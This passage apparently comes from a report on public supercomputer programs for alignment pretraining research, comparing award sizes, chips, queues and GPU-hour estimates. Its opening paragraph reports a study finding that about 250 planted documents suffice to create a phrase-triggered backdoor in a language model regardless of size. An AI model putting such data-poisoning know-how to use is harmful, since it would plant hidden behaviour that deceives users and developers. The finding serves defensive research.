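The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* features ten projects from the machine's first year, three of which study what language models learn from their pretraining data. One is the study by Tice's group. In another, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many malicious documents an attacker must plant in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. About 250 were enough, and the number barely depended on model size. The third, UK-LLM, builds models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages and also examines how much models memorise their training text and how much they generalise from it. It has used more than half a million GPU-hours, enough to train 25 of Tice's models.

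Geodesic Research received $500,000 worth of H100 time from the AI Security Institute, support that an ordinary applicant doesn't get. At $3 per hour, that is about 167,000 hours, more than the largest Innovator award. A safety group with a government partner can therefore work at a larger scale than the open routes for universities currently allow.

### Other programs

EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union and most European countries, runs shared supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland, where Myntti's group trained its 19 models. In 2025 EuroHPC opened calls for AI projects from companies, with a fast track for requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours and a separate track for larger projects. University researchers apply through its calls for science.

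A GPU-hour on LUMI may provide much less training than one on Isambard-AI. At the speed Myntti's group reached, training one SafeLM-sized model would take 64,000 GPU-hours if each half of an AMD card counts as a GPU, or 32,000 if the whole card does. On H100s it takes about 5,000. Applicants need to know how the program counts GPUs, and a short test of their own code would be a better guide than any published speed.

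NVIDIA offers grants of up to 30,000 H100-hours to full-time faculty at universities that award PhDs (NVIDIA, 2026). The hours expire after six months and can be used on at most eight GPUs at a time. Using the full amount takes 156 days of continuous training, which leaves less than a month to spare. It would cover five or six SafeLM-sized models, trained one after another at three and a half to four weeks each. It falls just short of two Deep Ignorance runs, which would need 31,264 hours and 163 days.

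Canada awards computing time to faculty members through a yearly competition, but anyone with an active account can use idle capacity on any of the national systems without an award. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) says many groups get as much time this way as the smallest awards guarantee. Short jobs that need few processors start soonest, so this arrangement suits a repeat of one of Korbak's runs, which would take about four hours on one H100. It also suits a longer run that saves its progress often and can continue in the next free slot.

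In 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety opened a free cluster of 256 A100s for safety researchers. Applicants don't have to justify alignment research as science or industrial policy. At the speed of the original Pythia runs, training a SafeLM-sized model would take about three weeks on 32 of the A100s, an eighth of the cluster.

The table compares the programs with the clearest published terms. The last column assumes that GH200 and H100 hours are equivalent.

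| Program | Who can apply | Largest award, GPU-hours | Chips | Time to decision | What the largest award could train (estimated here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Start-Up | US organisations | no standard amount; 3 months | one machine of the applicant's choice | 2 weeks | Korbak's main runs |
| NAIRR research | US organisations | no standard amount; 12 months | H100, GH200, A100 and others | up to 3 months | depends on the request |
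| AIRR Gateway | UK organisations | 10,000, or 15,000 with top-up | GH200 or AMD | about 1 month, including access | two SafeLM-sized models |
| AIRR Rapid Access | small and medium-sized UK organisations | 20,000 | GH200 or AMD | not stated | one of Tice's models |
| AIRR Innovator (closed) | UK organisations | 150,000 | GH200 or Intel | 1–2 months, including access | all of Tice's reported runs |
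| AIRR Open Access (closed) | UK organisations, science priorities | 1.4 million | GH200 | not stated | Tice's reported runs 15 times |
| NVIDIA grant | full-time university faculty | 30,000 | H100, eight at a time | not stated | five or six SafeLM-sized models |

Both national programs are hard for international teams to use. NAIRR requires every user to work through an American organisation, and AIRR projects must take place in the UK. Deep Ignorance, which had contributors from EleutherAI, Oxford and a British government institute, would have had trouble meeting either program's rules.

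### More demand than time

Isambard-AI's operators say every call for access so far has been oversubscribed. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that some projects have asked for ten times as much time as was available, and that the machine runs at over 90% of capacity.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports a more favorable evaluation, which the consultancy London Economics carried out for the British government. The evaluation found that capacity had been sufficient during the period it studied, when 43 universities ran 414 projects, but that demand was beginning to look constrained by the machines' capacity. The two accounts cover different periods. They also measure different things, since a call with a fixed budget can reject applicants while the machine still has idle chips.

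Charging users would reduce demand. When Olson raised this with Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, McIntosh-Smith replied that it would displace some socially valuable projects. In a May 2026 survey, 87% of users said they couldn't have done their work without free access. Users have an incentive to say this, but the figure is believable for university groups, because most of those surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues had no cloud budget.

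Olson reports that about three quarters of the machine's time goes to academic research. At 90% use, that share is roughly 32 million GPU-hours per year, enough to train 1,600 models of the kind Tice's group trained. Public machines are therefore large enough for alignment pretraining, but these studies compete for hours with research on cancer vaccines, climate models and dementia, and UKRI favors proposals with a clear connection to government priorities.

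The British government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, but demand may grow faster. Salmon describes a second report, by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours per year and forecasts 1.1 trillion by 2031. The absolute numbers can't be right as reported. Salmon also says national programs now supply 15% of demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours per year, about 100 times what Isambard-AI could deliver running continuously. If "billion" should be "million", they supply 5 to 6 million hours, which is plausible. Either way, demand is forecast to grow about 30 times, so the planned expansion wouldn't shorten the queue.

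One way to avoid the queue is to use older chips. Several universities in northern England share a smaller machine called Bede, and the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) says that Bede's GH200 chips are oversubscribed while its V100s, from 2017, have spare capacity. One of Korbak's runs would take about 30 hours on a V100 at 18% utilisation. Ten runs, enough to compare two conditions with five seeds each, would take the same time on ten V100s. However, outside users lost their allocation on Bede when its previous funding ended in July.

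### Small awards and short terms

Gateway's 10,000 hours are about enough for one comparison between two SafeLM-sized models, which takes 9,216 to 10,752 H100-hours at the speed Sam and colleagues reported. At the lower speed of the Princeton runs, the same comparison takes 12,200 hours, so it would require the top-up. At either speed, no hours would be left for a failed run or a second seed, and the award is too small to train even one model of 6.9 billion parameters.

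UKRI says Gateway is for first projects and tests, with larger calls to follow. This works only when a larger call is open. Innovator would have suited this field well. Even its smallest award, 50,000 hours, would have been enough to train two models from scratch at Tice's speeds, with 10,000 hours left for tuning and failures. If the runs were efficient, its largest award would have only just covered the scaling study O'Brien wanted to do, which would take 113,000 hours by the standard estimate.

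A small award also covers many more models if the design needs less compute. Adding aligned stories by continued pretraining, followed by post-training, takes about 270 H100-hours per model. Gateway's 10,000 hours would cover more than 35 such models, enough to compare several kinds of document with several seeds each. The published studies lack repeat runs most, so for many groups this would be a better use of the award than one large comparison.

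Three months is long enough for the training itself. Using up 10,000 hours in that time requires fewer than five chips on average, and a SafeLM-sized model takes six or seven days on 32 chips. Preparing the data takes months, however, and the three months start when the award does. Gateway projects can't postpone their start date once UKRI has made the award, and Dahan and colleagues tell NAIRR applicants to apply only when they are ready to begin. A team should therefore filter and tokenize its corpora, and test them on a small model, before it applies.

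Filtering on the awarded machine would also waste GPU-hours. A filtering run the size of Deep Ignorance's (2,880 H100-hours) would use 29% of a Gateway award. NAIRR offers machines without GPUs that are better suited to keyword searches.

Short awards are a bigger problem for a series of studies than for a single one, because a group that wants to follow up an unexpected result has to apply again, and the call may have closed by then. Some Canadian awards avoid this by lasting up to three years, with a yearly progress report instead of a new application, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. Access is less secure for Innovator projects in Britain, because UKRI can pause it if an urgent national need arises.

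### Scattered hardware and engineering skill

NAIRR's H100s are spread over five machines, two of which have only 80 each. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on either of those two would occupy the whole machine for eight days, which an operator is unlikely to allow. The program also offers A100s, V100s, Intel's Gaudi processors and several specialised AI chips. This variety suits the program's hundreds of small projects, because the committee can match each one to a machine. But a pretraining study needs many identical chips with fast connections between them, so only the larger systems are of much use.

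Hours on different chips aren't interchangeable either. GH200 chips, for example, pair the GPU with an Arm processor, so programs compiled for Intel or AMD processors have to be rebuilt. NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations* shows that DeltaAI uses the same design as Isambard-AI, with four of these chips in each node, so software set up for one should move to the other fairly easily. Tice's group has already run EleutherAI's training library on Isambard-AI. Zenith and LUMI have AMD GPUs, and programs written for Nvidia's chips can lose a lot of speed when moved to them, as the Turku group's 14% utilisation on LUMI suggests.

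If a committee offers a team two machines, the team should still train both models in a comparison on the same one, because differences in hardware and software may otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the data.

Public programs also tend to favour people who already know how to use a supercomputer. Isambard-AI's launch call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (June 2025), gave researchers one week to apply and asked them to show that they were limited by compute rather than expertise. Dahan and colleagues list a lack of experience at a similar scale as a common weakness of NAIRR proposals. A group that has never trained a model on 128 chips can't easily get that experience without an award.

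The small awards exist partly to solve this. A Start-Up or Gateway project lets a team measure its speed and build a record before asking for more compute. Similarly, Innovator applicants with no earlier award had to spend the first month proving that their plan worked, for example by using 10,000 hours, before UKRI released the rest.

SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* describes surprisingly low uptake of shared machines among AI researchers, who often prefer to buy weaker hardware of their own. It suggests that they learn from tutorials written for someone with full control of a single machine, and that they dislike waiting in a queue before their code runs. These explanations are guesses from anecdotes, and demand for Isambard-AI suggests that researchers will queue for good enough chips. But the complaint about queues is fair for pretraining,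 because the first few attempts usually fail within minutes and each new attempt may mean another wait.

Applicants can reduce that risk by running a few hundred training steps on the machine they want to use. Dividing the tokens in the full run by the measured tokens per GPU-hour gives the number of GPU-hours needed. NAIRR's reviewers ask for this kind of evidence, with the instruction "show your math!" A request based on the standard estimate alone could easily be a third too small.
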